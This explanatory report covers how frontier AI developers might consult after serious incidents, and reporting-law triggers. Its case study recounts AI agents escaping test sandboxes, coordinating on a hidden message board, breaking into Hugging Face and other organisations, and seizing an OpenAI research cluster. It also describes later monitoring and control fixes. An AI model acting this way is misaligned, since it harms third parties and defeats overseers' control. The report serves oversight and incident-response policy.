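# How AI developers consult one another after a serious incident when no one can compel them

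## What a consultation mechanism is and what it is made of

A consultation mechanism is a standing arrangement under which the companies that build the most capable AI systems meet after a serious incident to exchange facts and discuss what to do. It has no power to order any of them to act. A serious incident is an event in which an AI system causes severe harm, comes close to causing it, or escapes its developer's control, though lawmakers define the term differently. The companies are rivals and normally have good reasons to tell one another little. After an incident, they may need to talk within hours because a competitor's model may have the same fault, or an escaped system may be breaking into a competitor's network. The idea is older than AI, and allied states and large banks have consulted in emergencies on similar terms.

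People hold roughly three views of such arrangements. Some think consultation is useful in itself because no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone, as states and companies wrote in the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), on Government.nl. Others see it as a stopgap that delays law. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a law and technology centre at the University of Ottawa, made a similar argument in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, saying that non-binding statements do not replace regulation. Still others suspect it is a cover for collusion. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), raised a similar concern when he warned that AI companies' requests for antitrust exemptions could look like "moat digging", according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

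### The companies, and who could give them orders

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level of the day. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety non-profit, explains in *Our mission* that frontier AI means a collection of models that shifts as the field progresses, so any list of frontier developers soon goes out of date. In late 2026 five American companies clearly belong on the list: Anthropic, Google (through its laboratory Google DeepMind), Meta, OpenAI and xAI, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists under its parent's name, SpaceX. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia are more borderline. All three train models, but Microsoft and Amazon matter at least as much for running other companies' models on their clouds, and Nvidia for its chips. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba also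 belong, unless one reads "near" very strictly.

These companies have joined different groups and agreements. The table compares the Forum's members, taken from the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, with the signatories of two agreements from the autumn of 2026. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the six signatories of the first, the White House Accord of 29 September, which is a set of voluntary safety commitments. The company names for the second, the Paris Declaration of 9 November, come from a report in the Turkish newspaper Sabah, *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026).

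| Company | Frontier Model Forum | White House Accord | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | member | signed | signed |
| OpenAI | member | signed | signed |
| Google | member | signed | not named |
| Meta | member | signed | not named |
| Microsoft | member | did not sign | signed |
| Amazon | member | did not sign | not named |
| xAI | not a member | signed | not named |
| Nvidia | not a member | signed | not named |

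Only Anthropic and OpenAI appear in every column, and no Chinese developer appears in any. The Accord covers all five clear cases, but when its signatories met US officials on 3 December, they agreed to coordinate through the Forum, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA*. The six members that the Forum named in May did not include xAI or Nvidia. Nvidia leads a separate security alliance of more than thirty companies, formed in July, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not join (Uko, 2026, *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance*). So a convener, the person or body that calls and runs the meeting, could not reach everyone who matters through any one existing membership list.

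Nor could anyone compel all the developers to act. Enforcement power means legal or contractual authority to order a developer to act and to penalise refusal, and it exists only in limited forms. The day after the signing, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States is keeping a self-regulatory framework for the large developers. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, points out that the Accord leaves open when the government may intervene and with what tools, although the FTC might punish a company that breaks a public promise. The FTC could do so only after the breach, and could not use this power against a company that had promised nothing. European and Californian authorities can enforce their own AI statutes, but only within their own jurisdictions.

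Several governments have also set up AI safety institutes, but deliberately gave them no enforcement powers. Participants in a closed-door session of 36 experts in London in December 2025 said this was because developers voluntarily let the institutes test models before release, and would be less willing to do so if the testers could also punish them. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, a digest of the session, says that the points in it had notable support but no consensus, so it is better evidence of what practitioners worry about than of how often the problems occur.

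The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies are planning a standards body without government oversight, which they hope to launch by early 2027. Unless governments give it legal authority, it could at most bind the companies that choose to join.

### Sharing, reporting, responding and consulting

People often use "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response" interchangeably. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, separates them by timing, direction, purpose and participants. Consultation, added in the last row below, is a fourth activity that the Forum does not treat as a separate category.

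| Activity | Timing | Direction | Purpose | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | ongoing | many-way | collective learning and prevention | industry, researchers, government |
| Incident reporting | after an incident, within a set period | one-way, usually from company to authority | awareness and oversight | regulators and oversight bodies |
| Incident response | in real time, once someone has identified an incident | depends on context | containment and repair | internal teams, affected parties |
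| Consultation | after a trigger, within hours or days | many-way, though the first facts come mostly from one company | a common picture of the event, and a discussion of whether anyone should change course | developers, sometimes with government or outside experts |

Suppose Company A is testing an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own with software tools, and on a Friday night the agent breaks out of its test environment and enters a hospital's servers with stolen passwords. Company A, the originating developer, is doing incident response when its engineers cut the agent off and help the hospital clean up. It is doing incident reporting when its lawyers notify a public authority because a statute requires it. If Company B had warned A about a similar technique a month earlier, that would have been information sharing, of the kind the Forum's members do under a voluntary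 agreement. Companies A, B, C and D are consulting when they hold a call on Saturday to work out whether their own agents could do the same and whether to suspend that kind of test.

The Frontier Model Forum's account of incident response lists the outsiders an affected company may bring in: lawyers, forensic and technical consultants, cybersecurity contractors and, in serious cases, government agencies. The list does not include rival developers, so even with an excellent response plan, B, C and D might learn about the hospital only from the news. Incident reporting does not fill this gap, because the facts go to an authority that may or may not pass them on. In slides for a workshop at the US standards agency NIST two days after the brief, the Forum stated that it has no part in mandatory reporting.

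The activities can also interfere with each other. The Forum warns that a company will rationally limit what it shares if taking part in a sharing forum exposes it to reporting duties. The same should hold for consultation, where the facts are more recent and more embarrassing.

### From detection to follow-up

A consultation has six steps: detection, trigger, notice, meeting, concurrence and follow-up. At each step, the mechanism's designer must choose between two options, both of which have drawbacks.

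A consultation can start only after someone notices the incident. The mechanism's designer can leave detection to the originating developer or also accept outside alarms from employees, auditors, customers and other developers. The originating developer usually has the logs, and it may be the only party able to notice an incident involving a model it runs only internally. But it also has reasons not to report one. Disclosure brings reputational damage, legal liability and regulators' attention, as The Future Society notes, and incidents now surface mainly through journalism, social media and lawsuits. Outsiders have less to lose by reporting, but they see only part of what happened. For example, a hospital that sees strange logins cannot tell which model caused them, and the model's developer may never learn that the hospital was affected. Accepting outside alarms therefore makes detection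 less dependent on the developer but produces more false alarms.

The trigger is the condition that entitles or obliges someone to call a consultation. A damage-centred trigger requires proven harm to health, property or rights, so the companies in the example would wait until someone established that the hospital had suffered, by which time B's agents might have done the same thing elsewhere. A concern-centred trigger also covers near misses and hazards, so the companies might meet every week over minor matters, and senior staff would stop coming. The Forum makes a related point about reporting rules, which is that overly broad definitions make urgent cases hard to spot and vague ones lead each company to its own interpretation. A needless consultation probably takes less work than a needless formal report, since it ends with a short call and no regulatory file, and that is some reason to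 set a lower threshold for consultation. An automatic trigger, like the one that halts trading on a stock exchange when prices move too far, would remove the need for judgement, but no single number captures how badly an AI agent has misbehaved.

Once an incident has met the trigger, someone must notify the other participants. If only the originating developer can call a meeting, it can prevent one by saying nothing. If any participant can, a rival might call one to embarrass a competitor or to fish for technical details. An independent convener avoids both problems, but it must first learn of the incident, and the companies must trust it with the information. The Forum cautions that deadlines that assume a finished root-cause analysis produce premature and unreliable reports. A designer can avoid some of this by asking for a short first notice that covers only what the system did, whether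 it is still running, and what the others should check immediately. Such a notice will sometimes be wrong, and recipients may disconnect systems unnecessarily, but a full and accurate notice is of little use to a company whose agents broke out days before it arrived.

Developers must decide who attends the meeting. A handful of security engineers from four companies can speak frankly and move fast, but they cannot commit their employers to much, and they may leave out a company with the same flaw. A wider meeting with chief executives has more authority but is more likely to leak. Officials could bring intelligence about the attack that no company has, and their presence might reassure people who fear a cartel. It might also silence the originating developer, since the Forum says that the value of sharing erodes quickly once participants fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage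 or legal liability. One compromise is to let officials join for part of the meeting, which protects some candour but leaves them unsure what was said in their absence.

Another part of the mechanism is its concurrence rule, which sets how many participants must agree before the group calls a meeting, issues a statement or takes a joint step. The number can differ for each. Requiring unanimity protects every company from being drawn into something it opposes, and a unanimous statement carries weight, but the requirement also gives each participant a veto, which can make joint action much less likely. If six companies each have an independent 90 percent chance of favouring a joint step, all six will agree only about 53 percent of the time (0.9 to the sixth power), whereas at least four will agree about 98 percent of the time. Real companies do not decide independently. They will agree more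 often than this if they follow one another's lead, and less often if one of them expects to win customers while the others hold back.

Majority rule looks much better on these figures, but an outvoted company can decline to comply when nobody has enforcement power, so the decision in effect covers only the majority. The designer could also skip joint decisions and let each company decide for itself after hearing the facts. This is the weakest form of consultation but the safest under competition law, because a joint decision by rivals to withhold a product can look like a restraint of trade. Some developers have therefore asked for an antitrust waiver, an assurance that the government will not prosecute specified cooperation between competitors.

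Follow-up covers the record of the meeting and any check on what the participants did afterwards. If they publish what they agreed, outsiders can hold them to it, and in the United States the FTC might be able to as well, so their lawyers will make sure they agree to less. A confidential record allows bolder commitments, but nobody outside can verify them. Follow-up is also the time to fix the mechanism itself. Aviation and nuclear operators must rehearse emergencies, whereas many organisations' AI response plans remain untested, according to The Future Society, and confusion over who has authority wastes time in a crisis. Drills would help, although they take senior people away from other work to prepare for an event that may not happen.

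### Duties to attend, to disclose and to act

Under such a mechanism, a company may owe the others different duties. A duty to attend requires it to send someone when the convener calls. A duty to disclose requires it to hand over specified facts, and falls most heavily on the originating developer. A duty to act requires it to do something about the incident, such as pause, which means to stop specified training, testing or deployment for a time. An arrangement can impose some of these duties without the others. For example, it can require every company to attend and disclose but leave each free to carry on as before.

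Attending and disclosing can change what companies do even if they have no duty to act. Once Company B has heard how Company A's agent escaped, B's engineers can look for the same flaw in their own systems, and B's managers can no longer tell their board or a court that they didn't know about the risk. But B may still do nothing, and if A has paused while B has not, A may lose business. A duty to act would address this, but someone would have to decide what action was needed and penalise any company that refused. The companies could create that power by contract, but such an agreement would go beyond consultation and be much harder to get rivals to sign.

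Even the lighter duties need some penalty for breaking them. A voluntary group can expel a member that stays away or withholds facts, but expulsion is a serious threat only if membership is worth having, and it has no effect on a company that never joined.

The agreements of autumn 2026 contain little of this so far. Global News reported that the signatories of the Paris Declaration foresee early warning of serious cyber and AI control incidents. This comes closest to a duty to disclose, but the declaration is non-binding. The Cato Institute's summary of the White House Accord lists four commitments: internal controls, an internal team to run them, an external auditor and an independent board committee. All four concern how a company governs itself, so a company could honour them without joining a call about a competitor's incident.

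## The agent breaches of summer 2026: what developers told one another

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed, in that order, that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. The tests measured how well a model could hack, and the models should have attacked only simulated targets. All four companies were members of the Frontier Model Forum, so they already had a way to consult one another. But Anthropic said it had started looking for its own cases because of OpenAI's public announcement.

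### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish AI models and datasets, announced an intrusion into its production systems on 16 July (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The company wrote that a system of autonomous AI agents had carried out the whole attack, but that it did not know which model powered them. It had told law enforcement agencies. It had tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the work because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines.

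In a technical report of 26 August, OpenAI wrote that its agents had compromised parts of Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July while trying to pass a hacking test called ExploitGym. They had escaped the test environment by exploiting flaws in a server that supplied it with software. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack.

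OpenAI's staff had seen parts of this much earlier. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and some agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were doing similar things, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the software server. OpenAI took the server offline, told JFrog, the server software's maker, about the flaw the next day, and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By 8 July agents were back on the internet. The managers handling the July response did not know how significant the message board was.

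The two companies worked out what had happened almost by accident. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Another alert on 19 July started an investigation, and the next day OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two, and its own investigation had found the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's server. Each company had evidence that the other needed, and they identified the attacker within a day of comparing it. This is the episode's best argument for talking early, although Hugging Face and OpenAI are supplier and customer more than direct rivals.

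OpenAI (2026) told the public about the Hugging Face breach on 21 July. It described some of the earlier incidents at a security conference in August and gave the full sequence on 26 August. That day, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with the signals the company had missed.

Most of these dates come from OpenAI. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI gave them over a thousand agent transcripts. Each was so long that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said were often unreliable. OpenAI's own investigation was outside their scope, and they did not see its report before publication. So there is independent evidence of the size of the attack, but not of who inside OpenAI knew what.

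### One tester, several developers

Anthropic started searching its own records on Thursday 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the timeline. The company stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, after seeing transcripts in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. By Friday it had gone through 141,006 test runs and found that three models had entered the systems of three organisations. On Monday 27 July it notified the three organisations and Irregular, the outside company whose test environment the models had been using. It published its findings on 30 July.

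OpenAI's agents had broken through a barrier, whereas Anthropic's used an internet connection left open because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, even though Anthropic had told them they had no internet access. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions, as Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) also reported, so they could not have warned anyone if Anthropic had not looked.

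More cases involving Irregular followed. By 5 August OpenAI had disclosed a second incident, separate from the one involving Hugging Face. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's explanation that the fictional target of the exercise happened to share its name with a real internet domain. Anthropic reported the same coincidence in one of its cases. Both companies may have used the same exercise, or Irregular may have made the same mistake twice.

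Meta confirmed its case on 5 August, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Fortune (2026) adds that The Information had reported it first, so Meta may not have chosen the timing. A Meta spokesperson quoted by Willison blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Google confirmed only in September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, also in a test run by Irregular, as Willison recorded. Finally, Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and the same testing partner.

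| Developer | When the model broke in | Whose test environment | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | 11–13 July | OpenAI's own | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| Anthropic, three incidents | from April | Irregular's | 30 July |
| OpenAI, second case | before August | Irregular's | by 5 August |
| Meta | before August | Irregular's | 5 August |
| Google, three companies | May | Irregular's | September |
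| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | Irregular's | after 31 August |

Every case in the table except the attack on Hugging Face involved Irregular. (The UK's AI Security Institute reported another incident on 4 August, from its own testing of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, but it had given that model internet access on purpose.) A specialist tester shared by several companies can build harder and more varied exercises than each could alone, but one wrong setting can put all those companies' models on the open internet. The first developer to find such a mistake therefore has information that the others need immediately. If the developers had used four unrelated testers, the other three would have learned little about their own tests from a mistake at one.

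Irregular could have passed that information on, since it knew who its clients were. It wrote in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it had fixed the problems and that the necessary steps had been taken to notify the affected parties. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported Irregular's position that there had been no sandbox escape (a sandbox is an isolated test environment) and that no issues remained open. The timing of Irregular's warnings to its other clients matters for consultation, but Anthropic gives only the date it told Irregular, not when Meta or Google heard. A tester in this position also has reasons to wait, since its contracts may bar it from discussing one client's tests with another and a warning would reveal its own error.

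### How fast the warnings travelled

OpenAI's internal team observed in late May that agents could get out of a sealed test environment, and the server takeover was discovered on 5 July. The news became public about eight weeks after the first observation and 16 days after the discovery of the takeover. Anthropic began its search two days later and published the results a week after that.

The news about Irregular's open connection travelled faster at first. Anthropic identified its three cases on 24 July and published them on 30 July, and Meta confirmed its own case on 5 August. Google's confirmation came at least six weeks after Anthropic's discovery. However, Meta and Google may have learned of the problem privately well before their public confirmations.

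For the escape, at least, most of the delay came before the first announcement. Anthropic acted once OpenAI had spoken publicly, without needing a meeting to persuade it. To reduce the delay, a consultation mechanism would have had to shorten the time when only the developer where the incident began knew about it. That is hard to do because other developers don't know there is anything to ask about.

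OpenAI and Anthropic describe contacts with Hugging Face, JFrog, Irregular, other affected organisations and outside investigators, but mention no private contact with a rival developer. There may still have been some, since the Forum's members have an agreement for exchanging information and would have little reason to publicise a call. But Anthropic credits the public disclosure with prompting its review, and later thanked OpenAI for publishing details that Anthropic used to build simulated versions of the attack. At least for these two companies, the useful information seems to have come through public posts.

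Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance did not fill the gap either, because the three companies that stayed out of it, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, account for all but one of the cases in the table. The alliance might help its members defend themselves against attacks by agents, but it could not require those companies to report one to it. They could have volunteered the information, but they could as easily have raised it at the Forum.

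### What OpenAI and Anthropic did alone

OpenAI imposed restrictions in stages. On 20 July it blocked ExploitGym from running and cut the test environment's outbound connections. By 23 July it had shut down nearly all work with the family of internal models behind most of the attack, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model chiefly responsible and its derivatives. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. On 26 August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reported that the company's largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold, and that the work had come at "significant cost and delays to frontier research".

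On 31 August, Anthropic described its own pauses in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had suspended outside organisations' cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly suspended its internal ones, and paused the riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. By the end of August, both kinds of evaluation and most of the paused training had resumed. Axios reported these pauses alongside OpenAI's in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), but neither company said its pauses depended on the other's.

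Each company also chose its own conditions for restarting. OpenAI began to require automated monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. If a severe alert goes off and staff cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to certain practices. Testers should run the model in a sandbox without internet access by default, have it try to break out under supervision before the real test, tell it explicitly which systems are off limits, and monitor it in real time so that a person can intervene. A tester with several clients might have to satisfy several such lists.

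OpenAI and Anthropic stopped the dangerous tests within a day or so of realising what had happened, and they needed nobody's agreement. This is weak evidence that consultation is unnecessary, because stopping a test is easy and protects the company from another embarrassing breach, while a long pause in training can lose a company its lead. Before the pacts of that autumn, Anthropic distinguished pacing within a company, which it could do alone, from pacing across the field, which it said required coordination between government and industry. It wanted a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for pacing across the field as soon as possible.

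### When a consultation could have started

The companies' reports describe no meeting of developers that summer, so any account of what one might have achieved is inference. A meeting would have been plausible on four occasions.

| Date | Who could have called it | What it could plausibly have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | OpenAI | how soon other developers checked their test environments, including Irregular's |
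| 5 July | OpenAI | the restart of tests on 7 July, and so the attack on Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face, if outsiders may raise an alarm | the agents' takeover of an OpenAI research cluster on 19 July |
| 24 July | Anthropic | any tests that others were still running in Irregular's environment |

Late May is the earliest date because the date depends on when an incident was detected. Anthropic's January incident came first, but nobody noticed it until August. In May, only OpenAI knew that its agents were getting around their controls. A damage-centred trigger would not have applied, since OpenAI knew of no victim. A concern-centred trigger probably would have, because agents had reached the internet without permission, regardless of how the reporting statutes classify such an event.

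It is much less certain that OpenAI would have thought it worth a call. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies in a separate report, according to The Decoder. If each had led to a consultation, another report of agents misbehaving in a test might have received little attention.

A short notice could still have helped. It might have contained only a warning that agents in supposedly isolated runs were exchanging messages and reaching the internet, and a suggestion that others check for the same. Anthropic took about a day to find three incidents once it looked. If it had looked in early June, it would probably have discovered Irregular's open connection some seven weeks sooner. That would have been too late to prevent the January and April break-ins, and perhaps Google's in May, but in time to prevent any later ones. OpenAI might have benefited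 too, because someone senior would have had to approve a notice to competitors, and the managers who handled the July response might then have already known about the message board.

The best opportunity to prevent the attack on Hugging Face was probably on 5 July. OpenAI's responders knew that agents had taken over a server, and the tests would not resume for another two days. Engineers from other companies might have asked whether the agents had any other way out and advised OpenAI to keep the tests paused until it knew, though OpenAI could have ignored them. The responders also did not understand the message board, so any notice they sent might have described an ordinary compromised server and given the other engineers little reason to ask.

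By 16 July the attack on Hugging Face was over, but OpenAI's agents were still active. Only Hugging Face could have called for help, and it is not a frontier developer, so the mechanism would have had to accept alarms from outsiders. Hugging Face was already giving feedback to the model providers whose filters had blocked its analysis. If it had also found the name of OpenAI's server by then and shown it to a group of developers, OpenAI could have recognised the name up to four days sooner. That might have prevented the events of 19 July, when agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters and read hundreds of stored passwords and keys.

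The case for a meeting on 24 July is the simplest, because the information was specific and the other companies could use it immediately. Anthropic knew that a test environment built by Irregular was open to the internet. Once told, any developer using Irregular could have suspended its tests that Friday and checked the settings. The companies would have needed no concurrence rule, since each could act alone. But Anthropic would have had to decide whom to call first. It did not notify the three affected organisations until Monday, and they might reasonably have objected to competitors hearing about their compromised systems before they did. A warning that named Irregular and the fault but left out the victims would have avoided most of this problem.

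Common rules for outside testers would have required more agreement. They also look like the easiest joint step, because all four developers shared an interest in keeping their models off the internet and none would have had to delay a product for long.

The participants would then have needed to meet again, because the first accounts were incomplete. Anthropic's July search missed the January incident, which the company found only while collecting transcripts for METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. On 30 July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment, meaning how well the models' behaviour matches what their developers intend. It later concluded that the models had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way about whether their targets were real. Developers who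 heard only the July explanation might have closed the internet connection without trying to change their models' behaviour.

Deciding how much to publish after such a meeting is harder. METR acknowledged that its investigation might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It said this concern had affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but it stood by its conclusions. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. A convener would have to make similar compromises, and would have even less leverage over a developer that had not yet told anyone about its incident.

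## Incident-reporting laws: when an event counts as serious

Developers who want a trigger for consultation could use the legal definition of a reportable incident, since their lawyers already have to apply it. California and the European Union have incident-reporting laws in force, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Most of the definitions in these laws require that harm has already happened, so it is doubtful that OpenAI had to report even the July breach of Hugging Face, and more doubtful that it had to report the server takeover it discovered on 5 July.

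### Definitions and deadlines

California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
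- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model uses deception against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

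New York's RAISE Act will take effect a year after California's law, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that Assemblymember Alex Bores, who wrote the act, built on California's law. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, her office announced that developers would have 72 hours to report an incident.

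Both reporting duties in the EU's AI Act rely on the definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49) (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). It covers any incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

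Article 73 applies this definition to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the deadline runs from when the provider knows of the incident and sees at least a reasonable likelihood that its system caused it, and the first report may be incomplete. The European Commission originally gave August 2026 as the start date, but an amendment has since postponed the duties to December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 73 will therefore have little practical effect before then.

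The more important duty for frontier developers is in Article 55(1)(c), which requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The AI Office has been able to enforce this duty since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

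The EU's Code of Practice, which companies sign voluntarily, sets specific deadlines for reporting without "undue delay". Under its Commitment 9, as summarised by the Future of Life Institute, a signatory has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. It must then send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

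| Provision | Start | First report due | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | state Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, an appropriate authority such as the police |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | New York State |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | in practice, December 2027 or August 2028 | 2, 10 or 15 days, by severity | national market surveillance authorities |
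| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code | August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | 2 to 15 days, by severity | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

### Who receives the reports

Under the Californian and European provisions, reports are not passed on to other developers. In California, the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general may send reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. From January 2027 the Office must also produce an anonymised and aggregated annual summary. A competitor might learn from it that some company had lost control of a model, but not which flaw to look for.

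Early warning is one purpose of Article 73, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), but the warning goes to authorities. Authorities received a similar warning informally in the summer of 2026. Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about their incidents before telling the public, as TVN24's *OpenAI i Anthropic muszą złożyć wyjaśnienia. UE reaguje na incydenty z AI* reported. Officials can't have known about OpenAI's breach long before the public did, since OpenAI announced it a day after linking its agents to it. Anthropic took six days to publish its cases, so officials may have known for several days while other clients of Irregular, the testing company involved, did not.

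The reporting provisions do not stop a developer from warning its competitors directly, but they give it no reason to. A legal department that has just filed a confidential report may well think it has done all it needs to.

### Four kinds of trigger

A trigger can depend on harm done, a near miss, a dangerous capability or a loss of control.

Article 3(49) and most of SB 53 use a harm trigger, the damage-centred kind discussed earlier.

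A near miss is an event that could easily have caused damage but didn't. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (2026), Gomez, Harré and colleagues note that international aviation rules require no-blame investigations of near misses, but they found no binding AI framework that requires companies to report them. The Code of Practice comes closest. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (2026), Hennis points out that three of its measures refer to near misses. Signatories must consider near misses when they identify risks, and must sometimes update their safety framework or their report on a model because of them. But these steps are internal, and signatories must notify the AI Office only of serious incidents.

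Under a capability trigger, a developer that discovered in testing that its model could help someone make a biological weapon would have to tell others before anyone tried. The Future of Life Institute lists two such promises, both to governments. Anthropic promised to notify a US government body if a model needed more protection than its second-level safety standard (it has since rewritten that policy), and Google DeepMind said it would aim to share information if a model reached a critical capability level and posed an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. A capability trigger gives the earliest warning, but rival models often reach similar capabilities within months of one another, so developers might have to call a meeting after almost every major training run.

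A loss-of-control trigger applies when a model escapes its developer's controls, even if no one has been harmed. The fourth clause of SB 53 is a narrow version that covers only deception. Gomez and colleagues propose a wider one that would require immediate escalation if a developer loses control of a model, if someone steals its weights, or if the model helps with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They compare this with the World Health Organization's rules, which require a country to report even a single case of smallpox.

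### Gaps in definitions and data

Gomez and colleagues drew up a flowchart from AI laws and from rules in fields such as health and finance, then used it to assess which of ten incidents would call for an international response. It classed five as needing escalation, two as warranting an alert and three as needing no action. One of the alerts concerned Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, where security researchers got into an exposed database in under three minutes and obtained about 1.5 million access tokens. They did little harm, but a malicious intruder could have done a great deal.

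Some legal terms are too vague for a developer to apply. Developers have no scale for judging "serious harm to a person's health", and to apply the reference to fundamental rights, someone must list every relevant obligation and work out what a breach of each would look like in a company's data. California's thresholds are clear but very high, so a cyber breach affecting 10,000 people could fall well below them. Gomez and colleagues suggest a middle course based on the EU's rules on IT failures in finance, which use several moderate thresholds, including more than 100,000 affected clients and a disruption of more than 24 hours. Those rules also require firms to add up related incidents with the same root cause, whereas SB 53 and the AI Act have no working rule for this.

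The data problem is harder to solve by redrafting. A developer may see that its model helped someone plan an attack but never learn whether the attack took place, while the victim sees the damage but not the model's role in it. Gomez and colleagues call this "detection asymmetry" and treat it as an argument for mandatory reporting. It is also a reason for a group of developers to accept alarms from outsiders.

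Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that ten incidents are a small sample and that other assessors might have classified them differently. Their finding that the laws mostly apply only after harm has occurred is more secure, because anyone can check it against the statutes. They understate it in one respect. They write that stolen weights count under SB 53 if property damage results, but that wording comes from the law's separate definition for whistleblowers, which FindLaw reproduces. For reporting, stolen weights count only if death or bodily injury results.

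### The Hugging Face breach, clause by clause

The table applies the Californian and European definitions to the July attack on Hugging Face. New York's law was not yet in force.

| Clause | What happened | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, access to weights with death or injury | nobody died or suffered injury | no |
| SB 53, harm from a catastrophic risk | an autonomous cyberattack, but no known damage near $1 billion | almost certainly not |
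| SB 53, loss of control with death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but without death or injury | no |
| SB 53, deception of the developer | the agents got round OpenAI's controls, perhaps without deceiving anyone | arguable |
| AI Act, death or serious harm to health | none reported | no |
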